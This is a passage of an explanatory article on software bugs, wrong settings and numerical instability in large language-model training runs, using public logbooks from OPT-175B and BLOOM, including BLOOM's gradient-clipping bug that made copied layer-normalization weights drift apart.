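# Bugs found during large-model training runs: evidence from public logbooks

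## What a training logbook records, and what counts as a bug

A large language model uses billions of numbers, called weights, to predict what comes next in a text. A training run adjusts those weights on text, often for weeks and on hundreds or thousands of chips. A run can continue despite a mistake in the code or configuration, and the model may keep improving, but less than it should, until somebody notices. Developers of the largest models publish little about such mistakes, so most of the detailed evidence comes from teams that worked more openly. Meta released the full logbook of OPT-175B, a model with 175 billion weights, and BigScience, an international research workshop, kept chronicles while it trained BLOOM, a model of similar size. Other teams wrote long accounts after their runs ended. All of these records were written for readers who know how training works.

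### One training step

A training run repeats one short routine, called a step, often hundreds of thousands of times. In each step, the software first draws a batch, a set of text passages cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). Hugging Face's *The Ultra-Scale Playbook*, a guide to training on many chips, gives the usual batch size as 4 to 60 million tokens. The first Llama model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens in batches of about 4 million, which took about 350,000 steps.

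In the forward pass, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in the batch. The loss is the average of −log p over all positions, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical p of about one in ten. The backward pass then computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight moved a little. These values form a very long vector g. Its length ‖g‖, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is the gradient norm, and it measures how strongly this batch pushes the weights to change.

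Most teams clip the gradient g before updating the weights. If its norm ‖g‖ exceeds a limit c, the software multiplies g by c/‖g‖, which shortens the vector to length c and keeps its direction. Marin, a project that trains language models in public, began its 32-billion-parameter run with a limit of 1.0. Its engineers then saw that the norm was normally near 0.2, and they lowered the limit to 0.2 at about step 56,400.

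The optimizer then updates the weights. The widely used Adam method keeps two running averages for every weight, m for recent gradients and v for their squares, and moves the weight by −η·m/(√v + ε). Here η is the learning rate, which follows a schedule over the run, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Because of this division, some bugs are hard to detect from the training loss. If a coding error halves every gradient, m and √v both halve, their ratio stays the same, and the weights move almost exactly as they would have without the error, so the loss hardly changes.

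### The curves a team watches

Training produces a loss value after every step. The loss falls fast at the start and slowly later, with some noise because each batch contains different text. A sudden rise is called a loss spike if the loss recovers and a divergence if it does not. Engineers learn to interpret the shapes of loss curves, but their interpretations are far from rigorous. *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, a gallery of such curves in an online engineering handbook, warns that most of its explanations are educated guesses.

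Validation loss is the same average on text held out from training. If training loss jumps while validation loss stays flat, the cause is more likely to be the text in the batches than the weights. Validation loss can also mislead. During Marin's 8-billion-parameter run, the loss rose on some held-out collections while it fell on others. The texts in some of those collections always ended with a space character and the training data did not, so the model assigned lower probability to the final spaces as training progressed.

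The gradient norm and the size of the optimizer's update can change before the loss does. Marin's 32-billion-parameter run had loss spikes, and Marin noted in its metrics report that jumps in the update always came first. Update size is therefore a useful warning, but it does not identify the cause.

Throughput is the number of tokens that the system processes per second. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company trained SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on 11 trillion tokens with 384 GPUs. The team expected a throughput of 13,500 to 14,000 tokens per second. This figure must be per GPU, because 384 GPUs at that rate would process 11 trillion tokens in about 24 days, and the run took nearly a month. A drop in throughput makes a run longer and more expensive but doesn't necessarily harm the model.

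Benchmark scores come at longer intervals, because the team has to save a checkpoint (a copy of the weights and the optimizer's averages) and test it on a series of questions. A rising score is weak evidence that a run is healthy, since a damaged run can also improve. The team needs a reference run, an earlier or parallel run whose results at the same stage show what to expect. A forecast can partly serve the same purpose. Liang (2026) reported in *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* that the team behind a 129-billion-parameter model had published the loss it expected, 2.252, before training began.

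### How ranks share the work

A single chip would take too long to train these models, so the software starts many numbered processes, called ranks, usually one per chip. Under data parallelism, each rank holds a copy of the model and works on its own part of the batch. In an example from Hugging Face's guide, 128 GPUs split a batch of 1,024 passages. Each GPU can hold two passages in memory at once, so it processes its share of eight in four rounds before the weights are updated. An operation called all-reduce then averages the gradients from all ranks and sends the result to every rank. The copies start out identical and receive the same updates, so they stay identical.

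Tensor parallelism splits the weight matrices inside each layer across chips, because a large model does not fit on one. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) describes the usual scheme. One block of a layer computes Y = GeLU(XA), then multiplies Y by a second weight matrix B. Here X is the input, A is a weight matrix and GeLU is a function applied to each number separately. With two ranks, the software cuts A into a left half A₁ and a right half A₂, so one rank can compute GeLU(XA₁) and the other GeLU(XA₂) without exchanging data. The software cuts B into an upper and a lower half. Each rank multiplies its piece of Y by its half of B, and an all-reduce adds the two products. In the attention block, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, the software splits the query, key and value matrices by columns and the output matrix by rows.

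Some weights are too small to be worth splitting across GPUs, mainly those of layer normalization, which rescales the numbers that pass between blocks. *Megatron-LM* (2019) says that every GPU keeps its own copy of these weights and updates it locally, without exchanging the updated values. According to Hugging Face, the copies should stay identical because all GPUs in the group see the same numbers after the all-reduce and therefore compute the same gradients.

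The reasoning holds as long as the code and arithmetic behave identically everywhere, but the scheme doesn't check whether the copies still match, and during BLOOM's training some stopped matching. The reasoning also depends on the layout. In a variant called sequence parallelism, each rank normalizes a different stretch of the text, so the gradients differ and the software has to combine them explicitly. If a programmer forgets that operation, the copies drift apart without an error message. Ranks that apply dropout (randomly zeroing some values) to copied data must also all use the same random seed.

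### Four kinds of trouble

A logbook kept by the day contains whatever went wrong that day, and the entries mix problems with quite different causes.

A software bug is code that does something its programmers didn't intend, such as a text-cleaning function that deletes every minus sign, so that the model learns arithmetic from false equations. A wrong setting is an unsuitable value given to working code. For example, an engineer might copy a small model's configuration and leave the learning-rate warm-up at 100 steps when the plan says 2,000. Numerical instability can occur even with correct code and the planned settings. Two vectors in the attention block might grow until their dot product exceeds 65,504, the largest number that a common 16-bit format can hold, and becomes infinity. A hardware fault is a problem in the machine itself. For example, one chip out of 512 might occasionally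 multiply wrongly, and the all-reduce then mixes its bad gradient with those from the other chips.

These kinds differ by cause, but their symptoms overlap heavily. *Avoiding, Recovering From and Understanding Instabilities* (Bekman and Foreman, 2024) describes tests with a 104-billion-parameter model, run before BLOOM, that could not get past the first few thousand steps. The training curves looked like instability, but a large part of the cause was the software's default setting for the spread of the initial weights, 0.02, which was far too wide for a model of that size. For BLOOM, whose layers are 14,336 numbers wide, the team used √(1/(3 × 14,336)), or about 0.0048.

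The same tests also led to a proposed fix for a genuine numerical problem. The attention code multiplied two large matrices in 16-bit arithmetic and only then scaled down the result, which could already have overflowed. Scaling both matrices before the multiplication is mathematically equivalent and keeps the intermediate numbers small. Some cases cannot be classified. According to Bekman and Foreman, Google's PaLM team saw dozens of loss spikes at irregular intervals and never found the root cause. The team restarted from earlier checkpoints and skipped the batches around the spikes.

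From here on, "bug" means a human mistake in the code or the settings. A colleague could in principle find such a mistake by reading the code or the configuration, and it stays in place until somebody corrects it. Numerical instability and hardware faults are not bugs, and they matter here mainly when they hide a bug or are mistaken for one. A deliberate choice that turns out badly is not a bug either, such as when a team tests several learning rates, picks one and later wishes it had picked a lower one.

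### From onset to repair

Comparing cases across runs requires dating the same moments in each. The right-hand column below shows these moments for an invented bug in a run with 4 million tokens per batch.

| Moment | Meaning | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | The bug first affects the weights | 30,000 |
| First symptom | A curve or score first departs from its healthy course | 42,000 |
| Recognition | Someone concludes that something is wrong | 70,000 |
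| Diagnosis | Someone identifies the cause | 78,000 |
| Repair | Training continues without the bug | 80,000 |

The undetected interval runs from onset to recognition, here 40,000 steps. The diagnosis interval runs from recognition to diagnosis, here 8,000 steps. Exposure is the number of tokens trained on while the bug was active. Here the bug was active for 50,000 steps of 4 million tokens each, so exposure was 200 billion tokens. Of those, 160 billion fall in the undetected interval, and the team trained on the other 40 billion while it searched for the cause and prepared the fix. Pausing the run at recognition would have limited exposure to 160 billion tokens but left the chips idle.

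The time between a bug's first symptom and its recognition is worth examining separately. Here, the evidence was in the logs for 28,000 steps and nobody acted on it, a problem that needs a different remedy from a bug that leaves no trace in the logs.

Exposure counts every token trained while the bug was active, whether or not the bug affected it. The missing minus signs would corrupt a small share of the text, while a faulty optimizer would affect all of it. Exposure also differs from the amount of training lost in a repair. Marin kept permanent checkpoints of its 8-billion-parameter run every 20,000 steps. Under that policy, the last clean permanent checkpoint in the example is from step 20,000. A team that returned to it from step 80,000 would lose 240 billion tokens of training, which is more than the bug's exposure. The time lost depends on the size of the installation. SmolLM3's 384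 GPUs processed 200 billion tokens in under half a day.

### The public records

ML Engineering's *Resources* (2024), part of the same handbook as the gallery of loss curves, lists public logbooks from 2021 to 2023. The table adds the main records since then and the smaller OPT models, whose logbooks Meta released in June 2022 (Analytics India Magazine, *Meta open sources OPT-66B*, 2022).

| Model | Year | Parameters | Type of record |
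|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience tests before BLOOM | 2021 | over 100 billion | Notes kept during training |
| OPT-175B | 2022 | 175 billion | Daily logbook |
| Smaller OPT models | 2022 | 125 million to 66 billion | Logbooks |
| BLOOM | 2022 | 176 billion | Notes kept during training |
| GLM-130B | 2022 | 130 billion | Logbook |
| IDEFICS (text and images) | 2023 | 80 billion | Learning log and chronicles |
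| BloombergGPT | 2023 | 50 billion | Section of a paper |
| K2-65B | 2024 | 65 billion | Public curves, checkpoints and data order |
| OLMo and OLMo 2 | 2024–2025 | up to 32 billion | Papers, with checkpoints |
| Marin 8B and 32B | 2025 | 8 and 32 billion | Public issue tracker and retrospectives |
| SmolLM3 | 2025 | 3 billion | Retrospective |

Daily logbooks are the best source for dates, and they preserve guesses that later proved wrong. The engineers on call for OPT-175B filled 114 pages. But engineers write entries when something needs their attention, so a silent bug, which neither stops the run nor visibly breaks the loss curve, goes unrecorded until someone recognises it. Detailed logbooks also don't exist for every run. BigScience kept them for only some of its main trainings.

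Public issue trackers add the arguments behind each decision, though the record is fragmented. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists experiments with a discussion page, a page of curves and a one-line conclusion. The reasons are not on the page of curves, and the metrics report for one phase of the 8-billion-parameter run refers readers to a numbered issue "for narrative". Neither place includes what the engineers settled in calls or private chats. LLM360, the group that trained K2-65B, released 120 intermediate checkpoints, the data sequence of 1.4 trillion tokens and more than 40 metric curves. An outsider could use these to find a bug that the team had missed, but they are less help in establishing when the team first suspected a bug.

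Retrospectives usually name the cause of a problem, which makes them the easiest records to learn from, but they are also the least reliable on timing. Hugging Face complains that polished research reports leave out the debugging, yet says that in its own account it preferred an organized story to a list of everything the team did. Shorter summaries leave out more. Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025) condenses a long summer of training and sends readers to the retrospective for each spike and switch. Marin cautions that the retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, written after the run, may contain minor inaccuracies, and one of them affects estimates of exposure. The text describes the same increase in batch size as 50% in one place and threefold in another. The batch sizes it gives, 4 and 12 million tokens, fit the threefold figure. Anyone who relied on the 50%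 figure would calculate half the true exposure for every step after the change.

However complete these records are, they include only the bugs that somebody recognised. Estimates based on them of how long bugs go undetected are therefore probably too low.

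## OPT-175B: errors noticed when the run crashed or diverged

Meta trained OPT-175B in the winter of 2021–22 to roughly match GPT-3, a model of the same size that OpenAI offered only through a paid interface. The run often broke down in obvious ways. Machines failed, the loss diverged, and engineers had to restart training by hand. They could usually trace a hardware failure to a particular machine, but neither Meta's paper nor the accounts of the team's talks identify the cause of any divergence.

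### The run and its records

*OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reports that the run used 992 Nvidia A100 GPUs and batches of 2 million tokens. The learning-rate schedule covered 300 billion tokens, or 150,000 steps. *OPT-175B*, an online page of notes about the model, says training ran from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022, which is 63 calendar days. Susan Zhang, the paper's first author, has said it took 56 days, and the difference is unexplained.

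Meta's final progress update gives the total computation as 4.30 × 10²³ operations. Each GPU performed up to 147 trillion operations per second, so 992 of them needed at least 34 days. The run took 29 days longer than that. At $1.10 per GPU-hour, the cheap commercial price given in *Lessons from OPT logbook*, a reader's notes on the project, those extra days would have cost about $760,000. That sum covers every kind of interruption, so bugs can account for only part of it.

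Meta AI released the logbook along with its other development notes, according to its announcement, *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*. *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, a forum post, says the logbook covers months of round-the-clock work by nine people. *GPT-Free*, a news item on the release, gives the period as three months, which is longer than the final run and presumably includes the trials before it. In nharada's Hacker News thread, one reader noticed that the team kept the logbook in a plain document, adding new entries at the top. Another quoted an entry about the cloud provider mistakenly deleting the entire cluster while trying to add spare machines.

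Zhang also gave several talks about the run. In *Has It Trained Yet?*, Teague (2022) published unofficial notes on one he heard at a workshop in New Orleans in December 2022. Unlike the paper, the notes follow the trial runs in order. But they are second-hand and contain at least one error. They give the planned number of training tokens as 300 million, which would have lasted only 150 steps.

### The trial runs and a bug in the tensor-parallel code

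According to Teague, five engineers had about 1,000 GPUs for three months. They calculated that training would take 33 days, which left about two months to choose the design and settings. They spent the first month on about ten false starts. They began with settings from other work in their laboratory, then reduced the weight decay (which pulls every weight slightly towards zero), moved towards the settings OpenAI had reported for GPT-3, and adjusted the clipping limit. They often went back to the previous configuration.

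During these trials the team found an issue in the tensor-parallel code, which splits each layer's matrices across GPUs, and finding it resolved a complication. Teague does not give the bug's date, symptom or cause, or say who found it. The false starts took about a month, so the bug cannot have gone undetected in this project for much longer than that. It was found before the final run, so if the fix was complete, it affected no step of that run. No other clear software bug appears in the paper's account of the training process or in Teague's notes.

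Errors in such code can be hard to spot. If a programmer leaves out the all-reduce between two ranks, each rank continues with only its own part of the sum, and the loss may still fall, but more slowly than it should. It is unknown whether Meta's bug was of this kind.

Run 11 was the first attempt at a full run, using the team's best guesses for the settings. It stopped and restarted several times. The engineers lowered the clipping limit, set aside a few GPUs as spares, and changed the activation function from GeLU to ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Teague gives no reason for the switch to ReLU, but the number format may have played a part. A common formula for GeLU contains x³, which overflows once x exceeds about 40 if the software computes it in 16 bits, while ReLU has no powers. According to *Lessons from OPT logbook*, the team had also failed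 to get swish, another smooth function, to work well in 16-bit training.

The instabilities returned in run 12, the last that Teague numbers.

### Why the loss scale fell towards zero

The OPT-175B run stored the model's weights in FP16, a 16-bit number format, and the optimizer's averages in FP32, a 32-bit format. Both formats use some of their bits for an exponent, which sets the range of numbers they can hold, and others for a fraction, which sets the precision.

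| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Smallest positive number | Largest number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 6 × 10⁻⁸ | 65,504 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 9 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 3 × 10³⁸ |
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 3 × 10³⁸ |

Many gradients in a large model are tiny, and FP16 rounds anything below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ to zero. To avoid this, loss scaling multiplies the loss by a factor S before the backward pass, which by the chain rule makes every gradient S times as large. The software then converts the gradients to FP32 and divides them by S before clipping them and updating the weights. With S = 1,024, a gradient of 10⁻⁸, which FP16 would round to zero, becomes about 10⁻⁵, which FP16 can represent.

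If the loss scale S is too large, the largest gradients overflow to infinity. Meta therefore used dynamic loss scaling, which adjusts S during the run. In the usual scheme, the software checks the gradients for infinite values after each backward pass. If it finds any, it skips the update and halves S. After many steps without an overflow, often 2,000, it doubles S. A healthy run occasionally skips an update this way.

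In a failing run, overflows continue and each one halves the loss scale S, so eleven of them take it from 1,024 to 0.5. Once S reaches 1, the software no longer enlarges the gradients, so another overflow means either that a true gradient exceeds 65,504 or that the forward pass has already produced an infinite value, which no choice of S can fix. Lowering S also makes more small gradients round to zero. At S = 1/1,024, this happens to every gradient smaller than about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the weights that depend on those gradients stop learning.

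Zhang and colleagues noticed that divergences coincided with the loss scale S collapsing towards zero and a jump in the norm of the last layer's activations, the numbers it outputs. Larger activations may have caused the collapse. A weight's gradient is the activation it multiplies times the gradient arriving from later in the network, so if activations double, the gradients of the weights they feed double too and come closer to overflow. But the team reported only a correlation, and something else could have caused both signals. According to Teague, the loss scale often went wrong before the loss did, which at least made it a useful warning.

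Because of the same narrow range, gradients could also overflow or round to zero when the ranks averaged them. If 100 ranks each hold a gradient of 1,000, adding them gives 100,000, which overflows. Dividing by 100 before adding avoids this, but then a gradient of 10⁻⁶ becomes 10⁻⁸ and rounds to zero. Meta's code divided by √N before the sum and by √N again after it, where N is the number of ranks. With 100 ranks, the large gradients become 100 each and add up to 10,000, and the second division returns 1,000. Before the sum, the small gradient drops only to 10⁻⁷, which FP16 can represent.

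The gradient norm was a third signal. Before the final run, the team had removed parts of the Pile, a large public text collection, partly because they tended to cause spikes in the gradient norm of a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

### Restarts, learning-rate cuts and other interventions

When the loss diverged, the engineers went back to an earlier checkpoint and continued with a lower learning rate. They looked for a checkpoint at which the dynamic loss scalar was still at least 1.0 and after which the activation norm would trend downward. They could check the loss scalar in the logs, but they probably had to restart the run to check the norm, since it might behave differently at the new learning rate.

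An invented divergence shows what the procedure involves. Suppose the team saves a checkpoint every 500 steps.

| Step | Loss scale S | Last-layer activation norm | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 32 | flat | falling |
| 60,500 | 8 | rising slowly | falling |
| 61,000 | 0.5 | rising fast | falling |
| 61,300 | 0.001 | far above normal | rising sharply |

The engineer on call stops the run at step 61,300. S had already fallen below 1 by the latest checkpoint, at step 61,000, so the team restarts from step 60,500 with a lower learning rate and watches the activation norm. If the norm falls, the team has lost 800 steps, or 1.6 billion tokens, which is between four and five hours of work at the run's full speed of nearly 9 billion tokens a day. If the norm climbs again, the team tries again from step 60,000 and also loses the time spent on the failed attempt. The first symptom appeared at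 about step 60,500, and the team recognized the divergence at step 61,300. The table doesn't show when the problem began, because nothing in it identifies what made the activations grow.

Early in training, Zhang and colleagues found that lowering the gradient clipping limit from 1.0 to 0.3 helped stability. A lower limit has little effect with Adam if it shortens every gradient by the same proportion, because Adam divides by the gradients' recent size. It matters when one batch produces a much larger gradient than usual. If the norm is normally 0.2 and jumps to 2, a limit of 1.0 cuts it to five times the usual norm, and a limit of 0.3 cuts it to one and a half times.

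Resetting the loss scale S fixed some divergences but not others. The doubling rule may explain why. If a few bad batches push S down to 1/16, it needs ten doublings to return to 64, which takes 20,000 steps at one doubling per 2,000. Small gradients are lost during those steps, and resetting S fixes this immediately. But if the activations are still too large, the gradients overflow again at the new S, and S quickly drops back down.

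The team also tried replacing AdamW, its version of Adam, with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight by the learning rate times the gradient. The loss soon plateaued, and the engineers switched back. This intervention is the most likely to have contained an error of its own, though the published descriptions are too short to establish one. Teague describes an attempt to approximate SGD. One way to do that without new optimizer code is to choose a very large ε in Adam's update, −η·m/(√v + ε). When ε is much larger than √v, the update becomes roughly −(η/ε)·m, which is SGD with momentum and a learning rate of η/ε. With ε = 100, an engineer who forgot to multiply η by 100 would train at a hundredth of the intended rate, and the loss would plateau, as it would if SGD were simply a poor optimizer for this model. Neither account gives the learning rate, so we can't tell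 which happened.

A newer version of Megatron, the software library that handled the tensor parallelism, reduced the pressure on the activation norms and raised throughput. This is the only change to the code, as opposed to the settings, that the paper links to a milder symptom. The paper does not say what changed between the versions. The old one may have contained a bug, or it may equally have been correct code that did the calculation in an order less suited to 16-bit numbers, like the attention code in BigScience's tests.

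### How many of the problems were bugs

Hardware failures caused most of the interruptions. Zhang and colleagues report that they restarted the run manually at least 35 times because of these failures and took more than 100 hosts (machines with several GPUs each) out of service over two months. They estimate at least 70 automatic restarts from the difference between the two numbers, which assumes about one restart for each host removed. For a manual restart, the engineers paused the run, tested the machines, set aside those that failed and resumed from the last checkpoint.

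| Kind of trouble | Recorded cases | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Software bug | One, in the tensor-parallel code, during the trials | Teague |
| Wrong setting | One possible case, the choice of FP16 | Teague |
| Instability | Repeated divergences, no total | Zhang and colleagues; Teague |
| Hardware failure | At least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones | Zhang and colleagues |
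| Provider's mistake | One deleted cluster | A logbook entry quoted on Hacker News |

The deleted cluster was a human error but not a bug in the sense used here, because the training code and settings were unaffected.

The use of FP16 is harder to classify. The A100 also supports BF16, which has the range of FP32 and normally needs no loss scaling. Teague's notes describe the failure to use it as an oversight. If nobody on the team considered BF16, FP16 was a wrong setting that affected the entire run of about 300 billion tokens. If the engineers compared the two formats and preferred FP16 for its extra precision, it was a deliberate choice that turned out badly. Zhang discussed this in December 2022, eleven months after training ended, though the team may well have realised it earlier. BF16 would have prevented the loss scale from collapsing but not necessarily the divergences, since Google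 trained PaLM in BF16 and still had repeated loss spikes.

Restarting more than once a day also makes bugs harder to notice, because an engineer who sees odd behaviour after a restart can easily blame the machine that just failed. Later installations ran more smoothly. Slides for a talk (sam.onl, 2026) list 419 failures in 54 days for Llama 3 405B, a later Meta model trained on 16,000 GPUs. That is about one failure per 2,000 GPU-days, compared with roughly one per 600 for OPT-175B, although the two teams may have counted differently. Automation handled 99% of the recoveries for Llama 3, whereas people carried out about a third of the restarts for OPT-175B.

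### Why the team rarely found a cause

Once the loss scale S has collapsed in a diverging run, the model learns little or nothing from further steps, and each hour of waiting wastes about 1,000 GPU-hours. Someone was always on call, so the team probably recognized visible divergences quickly. The later SmolLM3 run had a seeding error, but its loss curve looked healthy, and its team noticed the problem only after comparing the run with a smaller model.

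However, the undetected interval starts at a bug's onset, which no one can date if the cause is unknown. Activations could grow for thousands of steps before they overflow. If a bug caused one of OPT-175B's divergences, the engineers noticed the divergence promptly, but the bug may have been present since the first step.

It is also hard to identify the cause from these signals. Activations can grow because of too high a learning rate, an unusual batch, an error in the scaling of a layer or a GPU that multiplies incorrectly, and all of these end in overflow and a falling S. To tell them apart, a team would have to restart from the same checkpoint several times and change one thing each time. On OPT-175B's hardware, 1,000 steps took between five and six hours, so five tests of that length would have occupied all 992 GPUs for more than a day. The tests would have taken longer if the divergence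 took several thousand steps to appear.

Zhang wrote in the abstract for a 2023 talk that the team's experiments would look rather haphazard because compute time was too limited to test every design choice and setting separately (posted by Fu, 2023, in *MLSys Seminar Episodes 76 + 77*). According to Teague, the engineers had no formal process for experiments and settled most questions by debate. They also lacked access to parts of the hardware and software they depended on.

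Many of the stability problems were hard to reproduce in smaller models, which made those models poor substitutes. The @Scale conference series lists the limits of transferring results from small experiments among the topics of the team's talk there. Size also did not reliably predict instability, since the team's 66-billion-parameter model was less stable than the 175-billion-parameter one.

The engineers usually responded by returning to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate at the same time. This made failures harder to diagnose because, when a restart succeeded, they could not tell which of the two changes had mattered.

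### Whether lower learning rates could have hidden a bug

Restarting at a lower learning rate could, in principle, have hidden a bug. Suppose a coding error adds a small wrong component to every update of the last layer, always in the same direction. The damage per step is proportional to the learning rate, so if activations reach the overflow limit after 5,000 steps at one rate, they reach it after about 10,000 at half that rate. The team restarts at the lower rate, sees the activation norm stay stable for a while and concludes that the problem is over. Since the schedule lowers the learning rate further as training proceeds, the run might end before the next overflow, with the wrong component still in the weights.

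A better loss after a cut would not rule this out. At a lower learning rate the weights fluctuate less from batch to batch, which usually brings the loss down quickly whether or not anything was wrong. Zhang and colleagues show that the cuts clearly affected validation loss, but this is compatible with both explanations.

The cuts may have worked for a simpler reason, which is that the learning rate was too high. Its peak was 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, twice GPT-3's, although the team largely followed GPT-3's settings. Among the smaller OPT models, the peak falls as size increases, down to 0.8 × 10⁻⁴ for the 66-billion-parameter model, but the 175-billion-parameter model has the same peak as the 6.7-billion-parameter one. The paper's description of the settings gives no reason for the higher value. If the team chose it to make the model learn faster, the cuts corrected an ambitious choice, and the divergences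 can be explained without a bug. But the 66-billion-parameter model was less stable despite its lower peak, so the learning rate is unlikely to be the only cause.

Overly large initial weights, which had spoiled BigScience's tests, are an unlikely cause of OPT-175B's problems. The weights in those tests had a standard deviation of 0.02. OPT-175B used 0.006, close to the 0.0052 that BigScience's later formula for BLOOM gives for a model of OPT-175B's width. The finished model also roughly matched GPT-3 on 10 of the tasks on which Meta compared them, which suggests that it was not severely damaged. This comparison is coarse, because the two models learned from different text and a modest loss of quality would not stand out.

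On balance, a learning rate that was too high, combined with FP16's narrow range, explains most of what the team reported. The main reason for doubt is that switching to a new version of Megatron eased a symptom that the engineers had been treating by lowering the learning rate. A direct test would be to restart from the same checkpoint twice at the original learning rate, once with each version, and compare the activation norms. If only the old version diverged, the next step would be to compare the two versions' code. Marin later changed the design of its 32-billion-parameter model to deal with repeated spikes, after other remedies had failed.

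## BLOOM: copies of the same weights that stopped being equal

BigScience trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, between March and July 2022. The team computed in BF16, whose wide range avoided the overflows that had disrupted OPT-175B's training. But the optimizer that handled this format was new, and an error in its gradient clipping caused weights that should have been identical on several GPUs to drift apart. The loss curve looked normal, and nobody noticed the problem for ten days.

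### The run and the trials before it

According to Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training*, company co-founder Thomas Wolf conceived the project, and more than half a dozen employees worked on it full time. The French supercomputer Jean Zay provided 384 A100 GPUs and 32 spares. Training covered 350 billion tokens in 59 languages and took about a million GPU-hours. BigScience (2022) reports that training started on 11 March at 11:42 a.m. Pacific time and that each copy of the model used 48 GPUs, so eight copies processed different text at once. The public log store, BigScience's *tr11-176B-logs* (2022), was still receiving data on 6 July.

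BigScience kept one chronicle of its earlier trials with a 104-billion-parameter model and two for BLOOM, one of which covers the preparations. BigScience's *Research workshop on large language models* indexes the project's records and explains how outsiders could follow the training log, which the team's software copied to a public site every hour.

The 104-billion-parameter trials were under way by 24 September 2021, the date of uploads to BigScience's *tr8-104B-logs* (2021). The team had made the model unusually wide to learn how to deal with instability, which it then encountered often. BigScience stored six log files for trial 11, created between 18 and 22 October. The logging software normally creates a new file at each start, so engineers probably started this trial six times in five days.

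Hugging Face says the team spent several months on the 104-billion-parameter model and calls it a complete failure because the loss kept diverging. The clearest human error in these trials was leaving the initial weights at their default spread, which was far too wide. The team also trained in FP16, but it may have had no alternative, since it got access to the A100s only shortly before BLOOM's training began. The engineers found that an extra layer normalization directly after the word embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, made training much more stable, and they kept it for BLOOM.

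BigScience trained BLOOM with Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which split the layers across GPUs, and Microsoft's training library, DeepSpeed. In January 2022 Olatunji Ruwase, a DeepSpeed developer, wrote an optimizer for BF16. Megatron-LM had one too, but BigScience chose DeepSpeed's because it worked with ZeRO, a method that saves memory by dividing the optimizer's data among GPUs. According to Hugging Face, the new optimizer arrived at the last moment, and the team had to fix bugs in it while under pressure to start training.

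### Errors that stopped the software

Some freezes appeared only when the team ran the software on all 48 machines, each with eight GPUs. To prevent them, the engineers turned on a setting that makes the program wait for each GPU operation to finish before starting another. They also had to divide the optimizer's weights into smaller groups to stop the program from freezing again. The setting looks more like a workaround than a fix, since it changes the program's timing and leaves the faulty code, wherever it is, in place.

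During the run itself, a bug in PyTorch, the library DeepSpeed is built on, sometimes left processes waiting for one another forever. This bug and other problems, such as full disks, stopped training several times for five to ten hours. One or two GPUs also failed each week. The team saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, or about every three hours, so it lost an average of an hour and a half of training when hardware crashed.

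All of these problems were easy to notice because training stopped. The clipping error had no such effect.

### How the clipping error separated the copies

Under tensor parallelism, each rank keeps a full copy of the layer-normalization weights, and the copies stay equal only if they receive equal gradients. BLOOM has 70 layers with two normalizations each, and every normalization has a scale and a shift for each of 14,336 numbers. That makes about 4 million weights, or 0.002% of the model.

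To clip the gradient, the software first computes the norm of the whole gradient, which requires adding up the squares of all entries across the ranks. Suppose two ranks hold different parts of a matrix, with squared gradients that sum to 3 on one rank and 4 on the other. Each rank also holds a copy of the same normalization weights, whose squared gradients sum to 1. The correct total is 8, but counting both copies gives 9. The software therefore needs a filter that counts copied weights on the first rank only.

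The software then has to shrink the gradients, and this step must include every copy. Megatron-LM's own clipping code builds two lists, a filtered one for computing the norm and a complete one for the shrinking. DeepSpeed's new optimizer used a single function for both jobs, with a switch that told it which list to return. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses BLOOM as its leading example of a silent error, and the accompanying slides show the exact mistake. A programmer had put the filter where the function collected gradients for clipping, so the optimizer clipped the normalization gradients on the first rank of each tensor-parallel group and left those on the other ranks at full size.

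DeepSpeed's *bf16+pipeline parallelism*, the change that contains the fix, supports this account. It lists "Also clip all tp rank parameters" among its steps, where "tp" stands for tensor parallel. The same list has several other corrections to clipping and to the gradient norm, so the developers had repeated trouble with this part of the code. Another step was to match the loss obtained with FP16, which was a sensible test of a new optimizer but could easily have missed this bug.

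To see how the copies drift apart, suppose two ranks hold copies A and B of one weight, which starts at 1. The clipping limit is 1, and each update subtracts 0.1 times the gradient. Both copies receive the same gradient, but the software clips it only for copy A.

| Update | Norm of the whole gradient | This weight's gradient | Used for A | Used for B | A afterwards | B afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
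| 1 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.980 | 0.960 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.960 | 0.940 |
| 3 | 4 | −0.6 | −0.15 | −0.6 | 0.975 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.945 | 0.970 |

The copies separate whenever the norm exceeds the limit. Otherwise, they move by the same amount and the gap does not change. Later clipping can widen the gap, narrow it or reverse it, as in update 3, but no step of the procedure makes the copies equal again. In a real model, the copies also pass slightly different numbers to the rest of the network, so eventually even their unclipped gradients can differ.

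### What Adam changes

The example uses plain gradient descent, but BLOOM used Adam, whose updates are proportional to m/√v, where m and v are running averages of the gradient and its square. With Adam, the copies separate because the amount of clipping varies from step to step. If clipping halved every gradient at every step, m/√v would stay the same and the copies would hardly separate.

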